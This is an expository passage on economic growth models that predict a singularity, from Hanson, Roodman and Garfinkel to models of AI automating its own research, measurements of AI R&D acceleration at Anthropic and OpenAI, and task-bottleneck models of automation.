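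The jump would come with little warning. In one of Hanson's illustrations, the new mode is almost invisible in 2040 and makes growth 6% faster in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Hanson admitted that it was hard to see how an economy could grow so fast, but pointed out that the speed of computer hardware already doubled every year or two.

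The statistical evidence is very weak. For one of the three jumps, Hanson compared the size of animal brains with that of an economy, which he acknowledged are different things. That leaves two jumps, and the date and speed of the earlier one depend on guesses about the population in 5000 BC. His fit also assumes that the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, a rate the world economy has never reached.

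### A date from stock markets and population

Johansen and Sornette fitted hyperbolas to De Long's series, to United Nations population estimates and to stock market indexes. A simple curve put the population singularity in 2078. They then added oscillations that get shorter as the singularity approaches, a pattern Sornette had studied in stock market crashes and breaking materials. This moved the best estimate to 2056.

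Their published range of 2052, give or take 10 years, comes from repeating this fit on eight versions of the population data, with a few points added or removed. Seven versions gave similar dates. The eighth, which stopped in 1970, gave a clearly different result, so they left it out. The margin therefore shows how much the date moves when a few points change, but it doesn't account for whether the equation is right, and their own simpler equation gives a date outside the range.

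They found almost the same date, 2053, in the Dow Jones index of American share prices, extended back to 1790. Here they discarded most of the possible fits because some of the values fell outside ranges they had chosen from earlier work on crashes. The best of the remaining five put the Dow at 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and at 100,000 in 2026. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in late 2021 and was still far below 100,000 in 2026.

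Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970. They compared this to a coin spinning on a table, which turns faster and faster until friction suddenly stops it. They took the slowdown as a sign that humanity had entered the transition to a new regime. It had come 80 years early, but they considered that close because 80 years is only 4% of the 2,000 years they had studied. This reading is a problem because both faster and slower growth then count as support for the theory.

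### Roodman's random shocks

In June 2020 Roodman published a more careful version of the single curve, which has also been on the preprint server arXiv since May 2026. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how likely a large change in economic growth was this century. His model takes the general rule from the start of this history and adds steady losses and random shocks. With $Y$ for gross world product, it can be written as

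$$\frac{dY}{Y} = (sY^{B} + \delta)\,dt + \sigma Y^{B/2}\,dW$$

The left side is the percentage change in output over a very short time $dt$. The term $sY^{B}$ is growth that depends on size, as before. The constant $\delta$, which turns out to be negative, represents the slow loss of knowledge and equipment. The term $dW$ is a random shock, such as an epidemic or a lucky invention, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the shocks.

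Each shock changes $Y$, and $Y$ affects all later growth, so a disaster in ancient times could delay an industrial revolution by centuries. Roodman chose the exponent $B/2$ for convenience, because it let him use the trick that solved the doomsday equation, which is to follow a quantity that shrinks to zero as output goes to infinity. Here that quantity is $Y^{-B}$, and it obeys an equation that financial economists already used for interest rates, so he could calculate the probability of every possible level of output at any date.

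His preferred data run from 10,000 BC to 2019, with one figure per decade after 1950. He estimates $B = 0.55$ from them (standard error 0.05), so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, whereas Kremer's $B$ of about 1 would double it. Starting from 2019 output, half of the model's possible futures reach infinite output by 2047 (standard error eight years).

Roodman checked whether bad ancient data could be responsible. He lowered all the estimates, cutting the oldest by almost two-thirds and the newest by 1%, and then raised them in the same pattern. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that errors in a single direction have little effect on the result, but it doesn't test the kind of error the atlas may contain, where the estimate for one date is too low compared with those for neighbouring dates.

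Other choices of data matter more. Starting the data in a million BC moves the median to 2041, or to 2060 if the data after 1950 are annual. The same method applied to population alone gives 2175. It fails completely for income per person, because the typical simulated history starts in 10,000 BC and explodes by 6600 BC.

The model also implies much faster growth than the world has had. Under the singularity rule given earlier, and ignoring shocks, an explosion in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. If growth starts at 3.7% instead, the same $B$ puts the singularity in about 2068. With data ending in 2000, Roodman's median date was 2031, so 19 more years of data delayed it by 16 years.

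He reports this misfit himself. If the model were right, actual output should fall above and below its predictions at random. Instead, its position within the predicted range rose in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has fallen every decade since 1960.

### What a chance of 10⁻⁶⁹ means

In the model, a $74 trillion economy starting from 2019 has about a 10⁻⁶⁹ chance of never reaching infinite output. That would happen only if random shocks pushed it into a decline from which it never recovered. This probability holds only if the equation and its constants are correct, and the chance that they are wrong is much larger.

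When the model is fitted to the whole million years, losses outweigh growth if world output is below about $77 million a year, and growth outweighs losses above that. Output a million years ago was about $50 million, and from that starting point humanity had a 98% chance of dying out in the model. Only one of the 99 histories that Roodman simulated took off. By 2019 output was almost a million times the threshold, so it would take an extremely unlikely run of bad luck to fall back below it.

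Roodman gives several reasons not to expect an infinite economy. The equation reinvests every gain instantly, which may be a fair approximation when growth is 1% a year but not when it is 1% an hour. It also assumes that people keep investing in the same way however much the world changes, and it ignores the limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the Earth's interior. When he added natural resources that production uses up, simulated output shot upwards and then crashed to zero, so the infinity in the simple model could be a sign of a collapse.

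Roodman still thinks the result is informative, mainly because of a theoretical argument. In Solow's model, growth is steady because one input grows steadily regardless of what happens in the economy. Over thousands of years, no input is independent of the economy in this way. Output supports population, machines, education and research, and all of them raise output. Roodman shows that a model in which every input both depends on output and raises it almost never settles into steady growth.

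This is true even if ideas get much harder to find. In Roodman's illustrative version, $\varphi$ in the idea equation would have to be below about −8 to stop the instability, and the evidence on American research productivity suggests it is about −2. Kremer's threshold was −2. Roodman's is lower because machines and education accumulate as well as people, and land matters less. The argument depends on population continuing to respond to output, but in rich countries it has stopped doing so. Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than economists usually assume, and could either grow explosively or collapse.

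### A loop that broke around 1960

The blogger Scott Alexander had already given a popular account of why the acceleration stopped. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) plots the doubling time of the world economy against the number of years before 2020, both on logarithmic scales. The points roughly follow a line heading towards the early 21st century, but level off around 1960, which Alexander called the year the singularity "was cancelled".

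He argued that smaller families broke the link between wealth and the number of researchers. Extra wealth went into machines instead, and as he put it, "tractors can't invent things". AI might restore that link by offering "a way to convert money into researchers". Hyperbolic growth could then resume, even if AI systems were not much cleverer than people, and continue until something else limited it.

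Alexander labelled the essay very speculative and credited most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. One of these was that the Industrial Revolution does not show up on the plot. On this view total output was already accelerating, and it then began to outgrow population and raise incomes, as in Kremer's model. Alexander found the idea fascinating but warned that it relied on judging heavily transformed graphs by eye. British output fitted a hyperbola only between about 1650 and 1850.

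He also claimed that an ancient Egyptian or a Roman with modern methods would have predicted a singularity in the early 21st century. The table of De Long's doubling times gives little support for this, since growth was no faster in the first millennium AD than in the millennium before. A logarithmic scale that counts back from 2020 also makes the line point towards the present, as it does in Deevey's plot. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* avoids this by plotting doubling time against the size of the economy, and still finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with size.

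In De Long's figures, the break comes slightly later than 1960. The doubling time was shortest in the 1960s, at about 12 years, then lengthened to about 16 in the 1970s and 18 in the 1980s. Slower population growth cannot fully explain this, because the number of researchers kept rising quickly. Each researcher must also have been achieving less, which Alexander allowed for.

### Garfinkel's case for separate episodes

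In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (September 2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century. He found very little support for it. Growth had clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thought a single change from one kind of economy to another explained this at least as well as a long-run acceleration did.

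Much of Garfinkel's case was about data. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also looked at archaeological studies that roughly estimate population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. Several of these show a burst of growth in one region, often when intensive farming seems to have begun there, followed by slower growth. This looks more like separate episodes than a smooth curve, though he thought there was a one-in-three chance that such data could not help settle the question.

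He fitted the general rule to population up to 1700 and found a likely range for $B$ of about −0.2 to 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero, which gives ordinary exponential growth.

Garfinkel also doubted that one equation could cover both farming economies and modern ones. Farming economies grew mainly by clearing land, spreading better crops and keeping more animals, and they depended on plants for almost all their energy. Modern economies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. He found it hard to believe that these differences were just noise around a single trend.

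Christiano replied that long lists of differences are a weak argument for a sudden change. If seven things affect growth, someone has to explain why all seven changed at once, because growth would speed up gradually if they changed at different times. Garfinkel answered that historians do link many of these differences causally, as Allen does with wages, coal and machines, though Garfinkel found none of these accounts fully satisfying.

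They came closest to agreeing on how little the ancient data can show. Output grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. Christiano pointed out that growth at that pace over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied output 13,000 times, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have accelerated. But if the figure for AD 1 is too low and output only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise before AD 1. That is close to De Long's estimate of a 50-fold rise and leaves almost no acceleration. Christiano accepted that an error of this size was quite possible.

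### Why B only has to be above zero

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of $B$. Any $B$ above zero produces a singularity, and Roodman's own estimate was 0.55. Garfinkel's paper showed at most that Kremer's value was wrong.

Garfinkel accepted this criticism and agreed that he should have focused on whether $B$ was above zero. His range for the years before 1700 is too wide to settle this, since it runs from slightly negative growth effects to almost exactly Roodman's estimate. He had also treated random shocks more simply than Roodman did.

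The two men were also asking different questions. Garfinkel wanted to know whether population growth had caused the Industrial Revolution, so only the earlier data could help him. Roodman wanted a forecast, so he had no reason to leave out the best data. But a forecast that gets most of its acceleration from the last 300 years cannot be used to distinguish a long trend from one large jump.

Roodman was open to the idea that growth came in episodes, and said the radiocarbon evidence was his favourite part of Garfinkel's paper. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than his own model predicted. When fitted to data up to 1700, the model gave only about a 10% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it actually was. But he objected that nobody had a simple theory of why growth should jump. In Hanson's equations, the beginnings of every later economy were already growing two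 million years ago, which is hard to take literally.

### A staircase and a straight line

Hanson's own numbers show why both pictures fit. On a plot of doubling time against output, with logarithmic scales on both axes, his modes form a staircase. The growth rate is constant along each step and jumps at the end. Over the hunting and farming eras, output doubled about 16.5 times, and over the two jumps that ended them, the doubling time halved about 15 times. A straight line through the middle of the stairs therefore falls with a slope of about 0.9, close to Kremer's $B$.

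The single-curve and separate-jumps models differ most in the long stretches between jumps. For the farming era, that means the 6,500 years before 1500, when the estimates are weakest. Even good data might not show which model is right, because Christiano had simulated accelerating growth with random shocks and found that the results often looked like two exponentials joined together. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, the best guess of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is that the past is a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, though he is far from confident about it.

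The forecasts differ more than the fits:

| Author | Pattern | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson (May 2000) | Separate exponentials | Probably a jump within a century, to doubling every one to three weeks |
| Johansen and Sornette | Hyperbola with a wobble | A change of regime in 2052, give or take 10 years |
| Alexander | Hyperbola until about 1960 | Steady growth, unless AI restores the loop |
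| Roodman | Hyperbola with random shocks | Explosive growth or collapse, with a median date of 2047 |
| Garfinkel | Probably separate episodes | Less reason than others think to expect an explosion |

A series of separate jumps can still lead to a singularity. If each growth mode lasts for about ten doublings of the economy and is 150 times as fast as the last, the industrial mode lasts 63 years, the next about five months and the one after that about a day. Infinitely many modes then fit into a finite time. Hanson did not expect this, because he thought growth would reach physical limits within a few decades of the next jump. Garfinkel also accepted that, given two past jumps, at least one more is somewhat more likely than not.

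On the hyperbolic view, the growth rate should rise with every doubling of output, so each decade without acceleration is evidence against that view. There have now been about six such decades. Hanson's general picture allows for long periods of constant growth, so decades of steady growth are little evidence for or against another jump.

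## The same equations applied to AI research (2008 to 2026)

In 2008 Hanson named machine intelligence as the most likely cause of the next jump in growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote for the same blog as Hanson, also expected AI to bring very fast change. In November and December they argued about who would get the gains. Yudkowsky thought one AI project could suddenly get far ahead of everyone else, while Hanson thought trade would spread the gains among many firms.

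### One project or many firms

Yudkowsky expected an AI to go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or hours. He argued that science had given researchers better tools and methods but had never redesigned their brains, whereas an AI that could rewrite its own program would improve the researcher itself. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear chain reaction grows if each fission causes more than one other on average, and dies out if each causes less than one. The Chicago reactor passed that threshold by only 0.06%, and its output then doubled about every two minutes.

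Hanson asked why tools had not already set off such a reaction. He imagined a company, UberTool, that used its own tools to make better tools and kept them to itself. Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the mouse, had planned something similar in the 1960s. His team built software to help them build better software, but other companies took up their ideas and the team never pulled ahead. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did only a small part of his team's thinking, so the feedback loop was too weak to set off such a reaction.

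Hanson's wider argument resembled Smith's. Firms buy most of what they use from specialists and learn a lot from their rivals, and he expected AI developers to do the same. He accepted that growth could be very fast, and his own forecast had the world economy doubling every few weeks. The equations in this history cannot settle the disagreement because they describe the total stock of ideas but not who owns it.

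In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated Good's argument as a question about returns on investment, asking how much extra thinking an AI gets back when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He looked for evidence in evolution, where the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over a few million years and the later improvements do not seem to have taken far longer than the earlier ones. He also argued that a larger number of minds is a poor substitute for better ones. His example was a 1999 game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players.

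Neither example measures the return on research into software. Yudkowsky treated that as an open problem, and researchers later studied it using Jones's idea equation.

### Computers as researchers

Work on AI usually writes Jones's equation with $\beta$ in place of $1-\varphi$, so a higher $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

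Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it does with a given amount of computing power, and let $C$ be the computing power that runs it. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is

$$L = C \cdot A$$

Doubling the efficiency of the software has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. Putting this into the first equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

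The growth rate of $A$ is therefore proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$ when $C$ is fixed. This is the general rule from the start of this history, with $B = \lambda - \beta$. Growth is hyperbolic if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and exponential if they are equal, and it slows if $\lambda$ is smaller. Ord points out that Solomonoff and Moravec had made the same substitution decades earlier.

Suppose efficiency is doubling once a year when AI takes over the research. Jones's simulation of history used $\lambda = 0.75$ and $\varphi = 0.5$, so $\beta$ is also 0.5. Each doubling of efficiency then raises its growth rate by 19%, and efficiency reaches infinity after about 5.8 years. If $\beta$ is 1 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 16%, and progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

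The model has the same structure as Kremer's model of population:

| | Kremer's model | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What feeds back | Better farming and other techniques | More efficient software |
| What turns output into more inventors | Extra food supports more people | The same computers do more research |
| Extra inventors from a 1% improvement | About 3% | 1% |
| How long a round takes | A human generation | Months to train a new model, less for small changes |
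| What stops it | Smaller families as incomes rise | Ideas that get harder to find, too little computing power for experiments, or work that only people can do |

The third row shows that Kremer's loop is the stronger of the two. With his suggested value for $\alpha$, growth accelerates in his loop if $\beta$ is less than three times $\lambda$, but in the AI loop only if $\beta$ is less than $\lambda$. The AI loop's advantage is that its rounds are much shorter. It also has no equivalent of parents choosing to have fewer children, although companies could use their computers for something else.

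Ord notes that this is strictly a model of an efficiency explosion, in which AI systems become cheaper to run but no more intelligent. He regards it as a rough lower bound, because developers could also work on intelligence.

### How often efficiency doubles

Researchers only need to measure the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. In Jones's formula for steady growth, technology grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as the number of researchers. If software efficiency has been growing faster than research effort, the ratio is above 1 and the model predicts an explosion once AI takes over the research. The ratio is also the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research to date doubles.

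Estimates outside AI range from well below 1 to well above it. If $\lambda$ is 1, the 2020 study of research productivity implies a ratio of about 5 for computer chips and 0.3 for the American economy as a whole. The forecast therefore depends on whether the ratio for AI software is closer to the one for chips or the one for the whole economy.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether AI progress could accelerate through better software, without more computing hardware. They compared how fast efficiency had doubled in several areas of AI with how fast research input had grown, and estimated that the ratio was between 1 and 4. Other studies have produced central estimates of 1.89 for language models, about 1.2 for computer vision and 0.83 for chess programs.

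Eth and Davidson's whole range of estimates is at or above the threshold, so they had good reason to take an explosion seriously. But their calculation assumes that AI already does all the research, and it relies on evidence from a period when people did the research and had more computers to experiment on each year. AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of computers may get smaller returns.

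### Two conditions instead of one

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. The economist Karthik Tadepalli objects to this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Yudkowsky had drawn a lesson similar to Tadepalli's from Kasparov's game.

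Tadepalli therefore divides research into many interdependent tasks. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of the tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. A software explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks but the total amount of AI labour does not grow, so each task gets a smaller share of a fixed stock of computing power.

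Tadepalli calculates a return for each condition, with 1 as the threshold:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The efficiency figure is the same ratio as before. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than research staff, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Capability alone passes the threshold in 37% of the simulations, and efficiency alone does in 7%.

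Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so the capability figure is less direct. It is based on the time horizon measured by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. He then counts only the 46% of the growth in time horizons that comes from better software.

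His 49% is the share of simulations in which both conditions hold, and he says it is not the probability of an explosion. Each simulation draws its inputs from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The most important input is the rate of efficiency progress, and learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. The estimates of this rate that he combined range from about 9% a year, for improvements that work equally well on small and large models, to more than threefold a year.

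Separating the two conditions improves on the single equation, but the model omits computing power for experiments and the possibility that AI does every task. It also treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as merely more efficient.

### Rounds that cannot keep shrinking

These equations leave out generation times, the time each round of improvement takes. In his August 2026 paper, Ord shows that a singularity requires these times to shrink towards zero fast enough and the total improvement to grow without limit.

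The hard part of reaching a singularity is shortening the rounds fast enough. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time still grows without limit, so no singularity occurs however much each round adds. But if each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and a singularity occurs even if every round adds the same small amount.

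More efficient software makes the next model quicker to train, and Eth and Davidson considered whether this alone might shorten the rounds. Ord doubts that the rounds can keep getting shorter for long. Some changes, such as rewriting the instructions and tools around a model, take seconds, but they affect only a small part of what makes AI better. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

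In continuous equations, Ord's double exponential is a narrow middle case. It could occur if each AI researcher's productivity rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. If growth instead happens in separate rounds of fixed length, a double exponential is the normal result of strong feedback. For example, if each round adds $A^2$ to $A$, starting from 1, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then over 3 million. This is roughly a double exponential, while the continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity in a finite time.

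In one path that Ord thinks likely, progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain and accelerates as AI shortens the rounds. It settles into a faster exponential when the rounds cannot get any shorter, and finally levels off. Ord does not find this reassuring, because a steady tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into each year even without a singularity.

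His results also imply that a few years of accelerating or slowing growth cannot settle whether an explosion will happen, because whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole future. A time horizon would go to infinity if a model completed every task of the kind tested without mistakes, even if it still lacked creativity or learned slowly. This is a reason for caution about Tadepalli's capability figure, which depends on time horizons continuing to represent research ability in general.

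### Measurements inside Anthropic

AI companies have begun to publish evidence about the loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, most of it written by its AI model, Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

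Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to the code figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher gets done. His conclusion assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree. Staff surveys are also weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and criticised its small sample and the framing of its questions, noting that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

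METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured results instead of effort. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Their main measure was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

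METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

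The 80% figure is open to challenge because companies also use computing power to run experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computers for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research computing}^{0.45}$$

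If AI triples the effective amount of labour, progress becomes 1.8 times as fast. If the company also triples its computing power for experiments, progress becomes three times as fast, and AI labour by itself accounts for only about 40% of the extra speed. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for such an increase in computing power reduces AI's share at Anthropic from 80% to less than half. Even if AI caused the company to buy the extra computers, a feedback loop that needs more computers each round is not a software explosion.

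The same exponents also lower the efficiency return of 1.07, which counts only the growth in research staff. If computing power for experiments had tripled each year over the same period, it would account for part of the past progress, and the return with a fixed stock of computers would be about 0.5, well below the threshold. The tripling is only an illustrative assumption.

### Measurements inside OpenAI

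OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which came out on 18 November with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, covers the computing and staff time that go into research, how researchers work and what they produce. Its best-known figures are for tasks that researchers hand to AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents completed without help:

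| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models may explain only part of this rise, because the mix of tasks changed and researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

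Each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, 11 times as much as before. This figure measures only running time, and some of the researchers complained of "AI slop". In an earlier report in September, OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

### Speed is not acceleration

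These studies are good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but to use the equations, we also need to know how the speed-up changes as AI improves. A single increase to 1.9 times normal speed is consistent with a faster exponential, if progress stays at that speed, but it could also be an early point on a double exponential or a hyperbola.

The timing suggests at least one cause other than the loop. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to four measures of AI ability. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models (AI models that work through a problem in steps before answering). METR also thought causes other than AI assistance had contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. A new kind of model can raise the rate of progress once without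 raising it again. Later changes may also be harder to track, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Company data can be used to test some of these assumptions. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. The share led by people therefore fell by about a quarter in six months. Tadepalli's capability estimate implies a fall of more than 70% over the same period. Using Anthropic's slower rate in his formula would lower the capability return from 3.45 to about 0.8, below the threshold.

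The two figures measure slightly different things. Anthropic counts work in which Claude did most of a task under supervision, relying partly on Claude's own ratings. Tadepalli estimates what AI is able to do, and companies may take time to hand over work that AI can already do. Even so, the comparison shows that the capability condition is less secure than an estimate of 3.45 suggests.

Generation times are also missing from the public evidence, and Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report them. Efficiency progress is the input that matters most in Tadepalli's simulations, and some of the evidence on it is secret. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. If Anthropic is right, knowledge still passes easily between rivals, as Hanson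 argued in 2008.

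## Feedback through the whole economy: automation, markets and bottlenecks (2015 to 2026)

AI that speeds up its own development raises total output only if firms use it to make and sell things. Economists who have modelled this effect on the wider economy since 2015 mostly disagree about how far machines can replace people and how much the remaining human work would limit growth.

### How automation could restore the old loop

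In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate, before 2100. He started from the loop in Kremer's model, in which better ideas fed more people, who had more ideas. Davidson dated the demographic transition, which broke this loop, to about 1880. Like Scott Alexander, he thought AI could restore it, because output could then buy machines that both produce goods and do research.

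Kremer's formula gives a sense of how much this could matter. In his model, growth accelerates if

$$\lambda > (1-\alpha)(1-\varphi)$$

For a modern economy, $1-\alpha$ can stand for the share of income that goes to inputs that don't increase when output does. Labour has become such an input, and it earns about two-thirds of income. With $\lambda = 1$ and the 2020 estimate of 3.1 for $1-\varphi$, the right-hand side is about 2.1, so growth does not accelerate. If machines replaced all labour, research spending kept pace with output, and the only fixed inputs left were land and natural resources, earning 10% of income, the right-hand side would fall to 0.31. Growth would then accelerate, although ideas would be as hard to find as before. With these values of $\lambda$ and $1-\varphi$, growth accelerates when fixed inputs earn less than about 32% of income.

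Davidson's other main argument, which did not depend on any particular model, was that 120 years of steady growth could not rule out another increase in the growth rate. Growth had taken thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Economists in the most comprehensive survey he found disagreed, and all of them thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey included only 20th-century growth rates and no questions about extreme outcomes.

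He concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain. He also found stagnation highly plausible, because slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They thought most of these were unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in explosive growth was not justified. The questions they left open included how strictly governments would regulate AI, how quickly firms could automate, and whether physical production would limit growth.

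### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus had already looked for signs of such an acceleration in economic data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021), which he circulated in 2015. Whether the acceleration occurs in his model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch from one thing to another when relative prices change. People spend a larger share of their money on whatever gets cheaper if the elasticity is above 1, and a smaller share if it is below 1.

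Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which the amount of labour is constant, machines become 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital (computers and software) is 1.25. Capital earns a growing share of income and growth speeds up, even though the rate of innovation never changes. If the capital stock keeps pace with output, the economy grows by about 5% a year when capital earns a third of income and by about 30% when it earns three-quarters.

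In Nordhaus's "singularity", growth accelerates sharply but output stays finite. Machines improve at a fixed rate, unaffected by the rest of the economy, so output eventually follows a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's model.

The model makes six predictions about what economists should see before an acceleration, and the data contradicted four of them. For example, the model predicted that productivity growth would be rising, but it was slowing, according to the forum summary *Are we approaching the singularity?* Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was unlikely before 2100.

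His tests are useful because they measure the whole economy instead of the most impressive machines. But they can only detect an acceleration that has begun to affect national statistics, and a new technology might change the elasticity. One of his indicators is capital's share of income, which he expected to rise towards 100%. In the American data that Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use, it rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. Automation may explain the rise, but so could greater monopoly power.

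### One task that machines cannot do

Growth and capital's share of income were both fairly stable in the United States for most of the 20th century, though we might expect them to have risen steadily if machines have been replacing people since the spinning jenny. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) explained this stability with an observation William Baumol made in 1967. When one industry becomes much more productive than others, its prices fall and it often shrinks as a share of the economy. Spending shifts towards whatever is still hard to produce.

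Their model divides production into many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so every task is essential. Each year, machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. People then concentrate on fewer tasks and get more of each done. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces steady growth of 2% a year. In an example that Aghion and colleagues plot, labour still earns about two-thirds of income when people do almost none of the tasks, because the few they still do have become so expensive.

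Growth continues in that example because people always hand over more tasks. The table below shows what happens if they stop. One task, which accounts for 5% of spending at the start, always needs people, and its output grows by 1% a year. Machines do everything else, and their output grows by 30% a year. The elasticity is again 0.5, which makes total output

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.95/M + 0.05/H}$$

where $M$ is the output of the machines' tasks and $H$ is the output of the human task, and both start at 1.

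| Year | Output of machines' tasks | Total output | Growth over the next year | Human task's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 28% | 5% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 24% | 16% |
| 10 | 14 | 8.8 | 17% | 40% |
| 20 | 190 | 22 | 3.5% | 89% |
| 30 | 2,620 | 27 | 1.2% | 99% |

Growth eventually falls to 1% a year, however fast the machines improve. More people could move into the human task, but that would raise output only once. Still, the economy grows 22-fold in the first 20 years, so growth can be extraordinary for decades despite a permanent bottleneck. The elasticity matters more for the size of the gain. If the human task's output stayed constant, infinitely productive machines would raise total output 20-fold with an elasticity of 0.5 but only 3.6-fold with 0.3.

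### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the lower figure, 0.3. They call the tasks that hold back production "weak links" and try to estimate from history how quickly these disappear.

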